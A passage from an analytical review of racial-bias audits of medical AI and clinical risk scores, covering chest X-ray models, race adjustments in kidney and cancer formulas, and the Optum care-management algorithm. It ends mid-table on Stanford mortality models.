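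Bernhardt and colleagues were also concerned about the labels. Suppose 100 Black patients have a disease and doctors missed it in 20 of them, whose images are therefore labeled "no finding". A model that has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes will appear to make no errors, while a model that detects the disease in all 100 will appear to make 20. The test and training images come from the same random split, so their labels have the same faults. To interpret a gap as underdiagnosis, an auditor has to assume that the test labels are right, which means the training labels are right too. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore saw a contradiction in saying that the model had learned its bias from the training labels. That inference is too quick, because even with perfect labels a model can do worse for a group if it saw few examples or if the disease is harder to see in those patients. However,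 an audit that relies on faulty labels will still miss the errors a model has copied from them.

The labels also contain many ordinary mistakes. When CheXpert's developers compared their labelling software with radiologists, its F1 score for "no finding" was as low as 0.76. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a perfect score is 1. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* describes a later study that tested four labelling tools, including CheXpert's, against three radiologists. EMJ's *Study Finds Age-Related Bias in NLP Tools for Chest X-ray Annotation* reports that accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 94.3%, but all four tools did poorly for patients over 80. If one racial group is older than another, errors that depend on age can look like a racial gap.

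A second critical letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms* (Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022), made a related point, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a joint reply to both. Their original paper had already conceded part of the objection, acknowledging that the labels come from clinical records and may contain doctors' own bias, which a model could then amplify. But they argued that if a model misses disease more often in Black patients, those patients are worse off even if lower prevalence is the cause. They also doubted that separate thresholds for each group were a good remedy, because small groups give unreliable thresholds and racial categories have unclear boundaries.

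Bernhardt and colleagues accepted that the harm to patients could be the same whatever the cause, but they cared about the cause because the remedy depends on it. Developers can adjust for differences in age or prevalence by reweighting the data or recalibrating the thresholds, but if doctors have systematically missed disease in one group, someone has to relabel the images.

### Resampled test sets

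The same London research group tested part of its objection in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021). They trained similar models on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and set one threshold per model so that the overall false positive rate was 20%. For "no finding", the rate in MIMIC-CXR was 25% for Black patients and 17% for Asian patients. In CheXpert it was 23% for Black patients. AUCs were largely the same across groups. When they tested each model on the other hospital's images, the gaps hardly changed, which suggests that the gaps came more from the make-up of the test sets than from anything a model had learned at one hospital.

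The researchers then built new test sets by drawing images at random, with replacement, so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence. The "no finding" gaps disappeared in CheXpert, and every group's rate moved close to 20% in MIMIC-CXR.

The mix of diseases may explain part of the gap in underdiagnosis rates between groups. The underdiagnosis rate pools all diseases, and some are harder to see than others. In the original study, the patients whom the model wrongly labeled healthy were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. In CheXpert, 33% of Black patients' scans show an effusion, compared with 41% of White patients' scans. A model that misses 10% of effusions and 30% of other diseases would miss 20% of sick patients in a group where half of them have an effusion, and 23% in a group where 35% do, even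 though its miss rate for each disease is the same in both groups.

One gap remained after resampling, in detecting pleural effusion. The models still had lower sensitivity and a lower false positive rate for Black patients in both collections, and a lower AUC in CheXpert. Differences in age and prevalence can't explain this, but faulty labels might. Resampling reuses the existing labels, so if radiologists or the labelling software miss effusions more often in Black patients, the new test set will contain the same mistakes. It also can't adjust for anything the records leave out, such as how severe each case was.

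Like the weighted comparison of Pfohl and colleagues, matching can hide a real fault, for example if a model performs badly on young people's X-rays and a hospital's Black patients are younger. A hospital also treats its actual patients rather than a matched sample, so if it used the Boston model at that threshold, the model would still label 25% of the images of sick Black patients as healthy, compared with 20% overall.

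### Models that recognise race

Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks can identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* reports that the networks also succeeded on outside data and on images so degraded that experts could no longer recognise them as medical scans. Age and tissue density didn't explain the result, and the signal wasn't confined to one part of the image.

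A disease model could use race as a shortcut, meaning a feature that is correlated with disease in the training data without being a sign of it. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of Black patients' scans have the label "no finding", compared with 31% of White patients' scans. A model could therefore lower its estimate of disease whenever an image looks like a Black patient's.

Gichoya and colleagues tested whether disease-detection models had learned about race by freezing a trained model and training a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. The new layer could predict race, and they concluded that such models probably detect racial cues and use them in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues repeated the test on CheXpert with two control networks. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.78 with the disease model, 0.78 with a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67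 with a network whose weights were random. The photograph network was not trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned to use race in reading them. The test therefore shows that an image contains information about race, but not that a disease model uses it.

They then trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, to check whether disease detection relied on race. Disease detection was about as good as before, and the network's internal features for disease and race varied mostly in separate directions. This is evidence against a strong racial shortcut, but a weak one could still exist, and the model's effusion scores did differ somewhat for Black patients.

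Staff can take a chest X-ray from the back, usually with the patient standing, or from the front, often with a portable machine at the bedside of someone too ill to stand. If racial groups differ in how often they get each view, a model's scores may also differ between them. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each view. A hospital can use this fix without knowing anyone's race.

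### Foundation models and radiologists

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images for others to adapt to particular tasks. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) audited one whose training had included more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They built three disease detectors on it and tested them on CheXpert, again with matched groups, scoring each by its sensitivity minus its false positive rate. For pleural effusion, the detectors scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than their average across all groups. The differences between groups were larger than in an ordinary network trained on CheXpert alone, which also performed better overall, and the researchers warned that the foundation model may be unsafe for clinical use.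 Both networks were tested against the same labels, so this audit can't rule out a labelling problem either.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used radiologists' labels instead of automatic ones for part of their audit. On 666 CheXpert images labelled this way, they compared CheXzero, a model that learns from X-rays paired with written reports, with three other radiologists. The model was about as accurate as these three radiologists or better on three findings, including pleural effusion, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.94. But the gap between Black and White patients in the share of missed cases was larger for the model than for the radiologists.

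This kind of comparison is the most useful because a hospital needs to know whether a model would be less fair than its current staff. But the sample was small. Black patients account for about 5% of CheXpert images, which would be about 36 of the 666, and only some of those would show any given disease. The reported p-value for one racial gap is below 10⁻⁹⁰, far smaller than so few patients could support. Presumably the test counted bootstrap resamples as new patients. The result needs repeating with more Black patients and more than three radiologists.

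Yang and colleagues also asked three experienced radiologists to guess patients' race from 480 X-rays, and the radiologists did barely better than chance. A new layer trained on top of the frozen model identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Yang and colleagues suggest that this hidden information about race might drive the gaps in diagnosis, but the same method also worked on a network trained only on photographs.

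### One threshold in two hospitals

Lotfinia and colleagues audited 133 models in the main part of their study and another 299 in a replication, far more than any of the studies above. They used more than 700,000 images in all. For chest X-rays, they paired nine public networks, including foundation models, with 13 findings to make 117 models. Each model had a single threshold, set to catch 80% of cases in a separate validation sample. The table gives the gaps within each hospital between the racial groups with the best and worst results.

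| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in AUC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median gap in AUC needed for significance | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |

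The authors conclude that the models rank patients about equally well in every group, but that a shared threshold produces different error rates across groups. They advise developers to examine the threshold before retraining a model. Retraining didn't help in their experiments, where the median gap in false positive rates was 9.6 points for networks trained on racially balanced images and 9.3 points for a network with random weights.

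The evidence is strong for unequal false positive rates but weaker for equal ranking, as measured by AUC. In Boston, the test could detect an AUC gap in a typical model only if the gap was about 0.08 or larger, so it would usually have missed a gap of 0.05. False positive rates are easier to measure because most images don't show any given finding.

Their results also help to explain the inverse pattern in the original underdiagnosis study. The group with the fewest false alarms often also had the most missed cases. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model caught 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients, with false positive rates of 13% and 28%. A model that gives one group lower scores will produce this pattern at any threshold shared by the groups. Whether the lower scores are a fault depends on whether those patients are at lower risk. With only the hospital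 held fixed, 114 of the 117 models had a significant gap in false positive rates. Holding the X-ray view and the patient's age band fixed as well reduced this to 88. View and age therefore seem to account for only part of the gap, and some of the drop may reflect smaller samples.

Two of their checks matter for reading older audits. When they pooled data from all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUC, although none did within either hospital. All the Hispanic patients in the test data came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so the pooled gap was at least partly a gap between hospitals. They also shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time, while one that kept each patient's images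 together did so 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

The pattern of errors also differed between the hospitals. In Boston, Hispanic patients had the lowest false positive rate in 89 of the 117 models. At Stanford, where the audit had no Hispanic group, Black patients had the lowest false positive rate in 68 models and the lowest sensitivity in 69. Thresholds that evened out the errors in Boston could easily fail to do so at Stanford.

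Lotfinia and colleagues report that Yang and others, in a 2024 study, corrected models in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology until they were fair on their original data, but the models were not consistently fair on new data. This may be because such a correction offsets the link between race and disease in one hospital's records, including any shortcut the model has learned from it, and the next hospital may have a different link. "No finding" is seven percentage points more common among Black patients than White patients in MIMIC-CXR, but only two points more common in CheXpert. Gaps also varied by location in the foundation-model audit of 2025, where CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional model on Boston images, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps elsewhere. A hospital therefore can't rely on a developer's fairness results and needs to test the model on its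 own patients.

### Skin and heart images

Audits outside chest radiology have mostly had too few patients from minority groups. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer Detection*, audited the model that won a 2020 melanoma-detection contest. Its AUC was 0.949 on the contest's own images but 0.850 on 603 images from a New York cancer centre. They used skin type, graded on a six-point scale from lightest to darkest, as a stand-in for race. Because the New York data included so few patients with dark skin, they compared only the two lightest types. They found no significant difference in AUC between these two, but this result can't show how the model performs on dark skin.

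The study adds a check of calibration in groups that nobody has to specify in advance. The auditor trains additional models on part of the data to predict where the risk estimates are too high or too low, then tests whether those errors recur in the rest. Shuffling one variable at a time, such as age or sex, then shows which ones matter. The winning model failed this test on both datasets. Its errors were linked mainly to age, and on the contest images it seemed more prone to overestimate risk than to underestimate it. An audit of AUC alone would have missed this miscalibration. But the test used an error tolerance of zero, so failing it doesn't mean that the errors were large enough to change anyone's treatment.

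In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested two models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, on ultrasound scans from a Boston hospital. The 599 scans included 505 from White patients, 43 from Asian patients, 27 from Black patients and 17 from Latino patients. One model's average AUC was 0.95 for White patients and 0.52 for Black patients. But each of the three test sets contained only four or five scans from Black patients, and the confidence interval for their AUC ran from 0 to 1, which covers every possible value. They concluded that they had too little evidence to call the models valid for any racial group, which is better supported than a claim of either a large gap or none.

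### From the test set to the patient

All of these audits measure only the model's output. A radiologist might catch the model's mistakes or come to trust it too much, and either could make the gap in patients' care differ from the gap in the model's output. The thresholds also weren't chosen on clinical grounds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose theirs to maximise F1, Yang and colleagues to maximise the Youden index, Glocker and colleagues to fix the false positive rate at 20%, and Lotfinia and colleagues to reach 80% sensitivity. A hospital that chose its threshold on clinical grounds could see larger or smaller gaps than any of these audits found.

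The test sets exclude anyone who never got an X-ray. MIMIC-CXR had race data only for patients who had been admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 images had no recorded race. The labels record what a radiologist wrote about each image, not what later happened to the patient.

A test-set audit can still help a hospital decide what to investigate. The effusion gap for Black patients appeared in both chest X-ray collections and persisted after the researchers matched the groups by age and prevalence. A hospital that plans to use such a model could ask radiologists to relabel a sample of its own effusion images without seeing the original reports. If the gap disappeared with the new labels, the old labels probably caused it, but if it remained, the hospital would have good reason to suspect the model.

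## Comparisons of risk scores with and without race

X-rays contain information about race even if developers don't want a model to use it, but a typical risk score has a short list of inputs, and its developers can choose whether to include race. An auditor can therefore build the same score with and without race, using the same patients, and compare how the two versions perform in each group. In theory, the best model that uses race is at least as accurate as the best one that doesn't. But real scores are built from limited numbers of patients and imperfect labels, so either version may perform better.

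### Colorectal cancer recurrence

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) used data from 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. All were patients of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large insurer and hospital network. The study's risk score estimated the chance that the cancer would return within three years, which could help doctors decide who needs frequent follow-up tests. The cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian patients (a category that included Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders), 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

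The researchers built four versions with the same clinical inputs, such as the cancer's stage and the number of affected lymph nodes. The race-free version used only these inputs. The race-aware version added race and let its effect vary with stage. An "interaction" version let race change the effect of every input. For a "stratified" version, the researchers fitted a separate model to each group. They tested every version on patients whose data they hadn't used to fit it. They set the threshold at 5% because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

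| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| AUC, race-free | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| AUC, race-aware | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Recurrences missed, race-free | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, race-aware | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, race-free | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, race-aware | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

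The race-free version missed recurrences almost four times as often in Hispanic patients as in White patients. Finding that gap required knowing the patients' race, so a hospital that drops race from a formula still needs to record it. Khor and colleagues recommend checking performance by group whether or not race is an input.

Adding race mostly shifted errors between racial groups. The versions with and without race each missed about 7% of recurrences overall. Judging by the recurrence rates, the version with race missed about ten more recurrences among White patients and about ten fewer among everyone else. Among patients whose cancer did not return, it also flagged about 170 more Black, Hispanic and Asian patients and about 100 fewer White patients. Net benefit rose slightly for Hispanic and Asian patients but fell slightly for White and Black patients and for the whole cohort.

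Including race most clearly improved calibration for Black patients. Without race, the predictions for them were not extreme enough, with a calibration slope of 1.51. With race, the slope was 1.09. The range of AUCs across groups also narrowed, mainly because the AUC for Black patients fell. Khor and colleagues count this as a gain in fairness, but no group's AUC rose, so it is a poor argument for including race.

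Small numbers limit all of these results. Only about 60 Asian patients had a recurrence, so the drop in missed cases from 10.0% to 1.6% amounts to about five people. The two more elaborate versions had too many terms for their data. Both had an AUC of only 0.68 for Hispanic and Asian patients, and the interaction version had a calibration slope of 0.58 for Asian patients, a sign that its predictions were much too extreme. The stratified version came closest to missing the same share of recurrences in every group (8.3% to 9.5%), but it missed more overall. All the patients had insurance and belonged to one health system, and the researchers inferred recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of care.

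### When one group's records are less reliable

Including race can also improve a score if another input means different things in different groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, examined family history of colorectal cancer. If doctors ask Black patients about it less often, or if those patients know less about their relatives' illnesses, "no family history" in the record is weaker evidence of low risk for them, but a score without race has to treat the entry the same way for everyone.

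The data covered 53,805 Black and 24,031 White adults, recruited mostly at community health centres in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the cancer (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely to answer "don't know", although a slightly higher share of them developed it within ten years. A reported family history raised the odds of the cancer by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants.

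In the race-free score, a family history raised everyone's odds by 26%. In the race-aware score, it raised them by 80% for White participants and 2% for Black participants. The race-aware score also gave Black participants without a known family history 38% higher odds than White participants without one. Black people made up 69.1% of the cohort, 66.1% of the riskier half under the race-free score, and 74.4% of the riskier half under the race-aware score. If a clinic offered screening to the riskier half, removing race would shift places from Black to White patients. The race-free score also underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. Neither score ranked people well, with overall AUCs of 0.606 without race and 0.613 with it.

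The argument about data quality is sound, but missing histories alone can't explain why the effect of family history vanished among Black participants. Suppose half of their family histories were missing and the rest were correct. The people with missing histories would barely raise the average risk of the much larger group with no recorded history, so a family history that truly raised the odds by 74% would still appear to raise them by about 66%. There must be another cause, such as relatives' cancers being misreported or people with a family history getting more screening. Because so few Black participants reported a family history, the change in who was flagged probably came mostly from the general 38% increase. Zink and colleagues attribute that increase to several causes, including access to care and screening. Their findings held when they added education, income and insurance to the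 model, and when they coded family history in other ways. A third version of the score, with a general race term but no separate effect of family history, would have shown how much each contributed.

*Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, a study of 522,105 primary care patients in two US health systems, found that the availability and detail of family history in medical records differed by race, ethnicity and preferred language. Including race in a risk score can partly compensate for incomplete family histories, but asking every patient about their relatives would address the cause.

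### The case for removal and the kidney equation

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made the best-known case against what doctors call race correction. They argue that race is not a reliable proxy for genetic difference, and that formulas which adjust for it build a mistaken idea of biology into everyday care. They also warn that many of the adjustments could direct attention or resources towards White patients. One heart failure score adds three points for any patient who isn't Black, so Black patients appear to be at lower risk of death and may get less care. A calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean section predicts a lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women, which may discourage doctors from offering them the choice. Marital status and type of insurance also correlated with success in the study behind that calculator, but its developers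 left them out.

The most influential example is an equation that estimates the glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, from the level of a waste product called creatinine. The equation is not a risk score, but it raises the same issue of whether to include race. A lower estimate means worse kidney function. One widely used version multiplied the result by 1.21 for Black patients, and a later one by 1.159. Developers justified this with evidence that Black people had higher average creatinine levels. Some attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, but later analyses called that explanation into question.

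The multiplier mattered most for transplants. Patients not yet on dialysis need an estimate below 20 to earn priority on the waiting list, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. For two patients of the same age, sex and creatinine level, the later equation might give 18 for the White patient and 20.9 for the Black patient, so only the White patient would start to gain waiting time. The equation also had no category for people of mixed race. The National Academies describe a woman with one Black parent who asked her kidney specialist to list her as White so that she would qualify.

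Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that removing the race multiplier might lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment of Black patients. They argue that as long as the cause of the difference in creatinine remains uncertain, doctors should prefer the practice that may reduce inequities. They want clinicians to ask whether a race correction is likely to relieve or worsen inequities, and medical specialties to review their own tools, but they don't propose deleting every race term at once.

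### The case for keeping race

Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that removing race from risk assessment would harm patients of all races. Manski, an economist, assumes that the doctor wants the best for each patient and knows the true risk for every combination of recorded characteristics. A doctor who knows a patient's race as well as the usual clinical information can still make the decision they would have made without knowing race, so knowing it can't make care worse. It improves care whenever it changes the best decision for some patients.

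In Manski's view, it doesn't matter for predicting risk whether race is social or biological, or whether it causes disease. Doctors use a mother's breast cancer to predict her daughter's risk without knowing how much of the link comes from genes and how much from a shared environment, and he sees no reason to treat race differently. He accepts that DNA and better data on patients' surroundings might one day make race unnecessary. He also understands why some patients fear that doctors will misuse race, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to let that fear prevent better predictions.

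Manski's logic is valid, but it depends on assumptions that don't hold in the kidney case. He assumes that one patient's care doesn't affect another's, but a kidney given to one person is unavailable to the next. He also assumes that the doctor knows the true risks. Developers have to estimate them, and the interaction version of the colorectal score shows that extra race terms can make the estimates worse. If the label is biased, a race term may reproduce that bias more closely.

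Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, measured how much it matters to leave race out of a risk score, assuming the score that includes race is right. They made race-free versions of established scores for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. To do this, they calculated each person's risk as if they were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian in turn, then averaged the results, weighting each group by how common it was among people with the same other risk factors. The race-free scores underestimated Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer.

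Yet few decisions changed.

| | Cardiovascular disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statins | Preventive drugs | CT screening |
| Threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2.0% |
| Same decision with or without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit of the race-free score, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Added by using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

Most people's risk is well above or below the threshold, so a moderate error in the estimate doesn't affect their care. The people whose care does change are close to the threshold, where the benefits and harms of treatment nearly cancel out. No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases.

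Using race in the score adds more benefit when statins are rationed. If only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12% (about a quarter of those eligible) could get them, using race would add about 80 per 10,000 to a net benefit of 533 for Black people. The gain is larger because some of the people whom a race-free score wrongly excluded would be far above the 7.5% risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

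Coots and colleagues assumed that the race-aware scores were accurate, so the scores without race could not perform better in their comparison. The study estimates the loss from dropping a correct race term but doesn't test whether the term is correct. They also couldn't retrain the scores without race. Developers who do retrain can add other inputs that make up for some of the loss, as the American Heart Association did for its race-free PREVENT equations.

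### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this dispute is about facts that differ from tool to tool. Experiments can show whether race improves predictions beyond the model's other inputs, how many decisions it changes, whom those changes help, and whether a better measurement would make race unnecessary. Khor and colleagues cite tools for kidney function and childhood urinary infections in which other researchers replaced race without making predictions worse for any group.

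For kidneys, one such measurement is cystatin C, a protein in the blood that depends less on muscle mass than creatinine does. Khor and colleagues cite research in which leaving race out of a kidney equation led to underestimates of kidney function in Black people relative to White people. Undark's opinion piece *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) is therefore too broad when it suggests that removing race made the science more accurate.

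Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Khor and colleagues contrast two ideas of fairness. Under one, patients with the same clinical characteristics get the same care, which favours leaving race out of the risk score. Under the other, a disadvantaged group gets more care so that its outcomes catch up, which can favour including race. While the facts are uncertain, Vyas and colleagues would lean towards reducing inequities, and Manski towards the most accurate prediction available.

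Using race may also do harm in itself, by encouraging doctors and patients to see it as biological. Manski asks critics of using race to show that the social benefit of removing it exceeds the harm to patient care. The results from Coots and colleagues make that easier to show for decisions such as statins, where dropping race does little harm to patient care, and harder where treatment is scarce. But scarcity isn't always a reason to keep race. Donor kidneys are very scarce, and there the race term put Black patients at a disadvantage.

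### Removal in 2026

*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools*, a brief published in November 2026 by the US health policy organisation KFF, reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions are moving away from race-based tools. The equation for estimating kidney function has changed the most. Laboratories used to report two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. In 2021 a task force of two national kidney organisations recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a version refitted without race.

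Five years later, *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reported that health systems had still adopted it unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free estimates for medication decisions. Progress on other tools can be slow even with political support. A New York City coalition reported that, after two years, seven health systems had dropped race from one of its three priority algorithms.

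The best evidence on patients' outcomes comes from transplants. In January 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to find Black candidates whose waiting time the old equation had cut short and to credit them with the lost time. Researchers compared transplant rates before and after this change, using records from January 2022 to June 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 21,000 Black candidates gained time, with a median gain of 1.7 years, and that the average wait is three to five years. Mass General Brigham, where some of the researchers work, reports that the change was associated with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The study was not randomized, so other changes in the same period could have contributed. It also measures the effect of restoring lost time, not the effect of using a new equation for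 future patients.

Waiting-time corrections missed many of the patients they were meant to help. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre. Only 109 had their waiting time corrected, while 104 lacked the old laboratory results needed to support a correction. Another 26 had already received a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died. Hospitals could look for these patients only because their records included race.

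## Audits of tools in clinical use

When a hospital already uses a tool, an auditor can study the threshold that staff act on, the patients they choose and the help those patients get. A stored test set contains none of this. But the tool also affects the data, which makes the usual measures harder to interpret.

The hospital described earlier sends a nurse to everyone with a readmission risk of 20% or above. Before the visits began, the score had flagged 75% of the patients who were readmitted in group A and 60% in group B. The visits might then prevent a third of the readmissions among flagged patients in group A but none in group B, for example because the nurses don't speak the language of many patients in group B. In group A, 60 flagged patients would return to hospital instead of 90, and the 30 whose readmissions were prevented would count as false positives. The same 30 unflagged patients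 would still return, so sensitivity would appear to fall to 67%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 15 points to 7, and an auditor might report progress even though only group A had benefited.

### The care-management algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, audited a commercial risk score that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers applied scores of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the score's inputs, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later medical records, which outside auditors of commercial software rarely get.

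The audit compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment in the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctor to consider whether the programme would help.

At the 97th percentile of the tool's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Health measurements also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in White patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the difference in blood sugar control alone would imply a 30% difference in death rates.

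A Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the same year the score was meant to predict, so the result doesn't forecast what a better score would achieve.

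### How the label hid the problem

The score used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year. The hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. The cost predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

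Cost is a poor measure of need if equally sick people get different amounts of care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and mistrust of doctors, but they didn't measure how much each contributed.

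This kind of error, called label bias, arises when the recorded outcome differs from what the score is supposed to measure, and differs more for one group than another. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A score that predicts cost perfectly will give the same $6,000 prediction to a White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. An auditor who compared the score with actual costs would find no error in either group, even though the bias remains. To detect it, the auditor must have a second outcome that reflects need more closely, which auditors of public X-ray collections usually don't have.

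The researchers then trained three new scores, again without race, each to predict a different outcome. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows how much of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, and what share of those patients were Black.

| Label used for training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
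|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three scores are fairly similar at finding expensive or sick patients, but the choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients. A developer who looked only at overall performance would have had little reason to notice this difference.

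Predicting chronic conditions probably doesn't fully remove label bias. The number of recorded conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker, so the true gap in illness may have been larger than the audit found.

### How doctors and the manufacturer responded

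Because the hospital was using the score, the researchers could check whether doctors corrected for its bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Doctors had extra information about their patients but made little difference to the racial mix, although enrolment also depended on administrative factors that the simulation left out.

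Doctors' expertise did not correct the problem at this hospital, which matters because the manufacturer's defence relied on human judgement. Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost to select patients, according to Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. An Optum spokesman quoted in PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* said that such tools should never replace a doctor's expertise.

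New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019. GovTech reports that they told the company to show that the product Impact Pro was not discriminatory or to stop using it. In the letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the regulators objected to using past spending to assess current patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to build such improvements into a later version. This was a test on past data, so it doesn't show that Black patients later got more help.

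### Two models for end-of-life planning

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit of two models at Stanford Health Care in California that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. Doctors can use them to decide which patients to talk to about the care they would want near the end of life (advance care planning). Epic, a vendor of electronic medical records, supplied one model, and Stanford developed the other. Neither uses race. The audit covered primary care, cancer wards and general hospital wards. The general wards were already using Stanford's model for advance care planning, while primary care and the cancer wards were still planning their programmes.

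Waiting for deaths would have taken too long, so the researchers asked clinicians the "surprise question" of whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care. The researchers counted "no" as a positive label.

| Setting and model | Answers | Threshold | Flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 15% | 9% | 37% | 83% |
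| Cancer wards, Epic | 150 | 45% | 21% | 27% | 88% |
| Cancer wards, Stanford | 114 | 25% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| General wards, Epic | 305 | 45% | 11% | 20% | 76% |
| General wards, Stanford | 225 | 25% | 38% | 69% | 80% |

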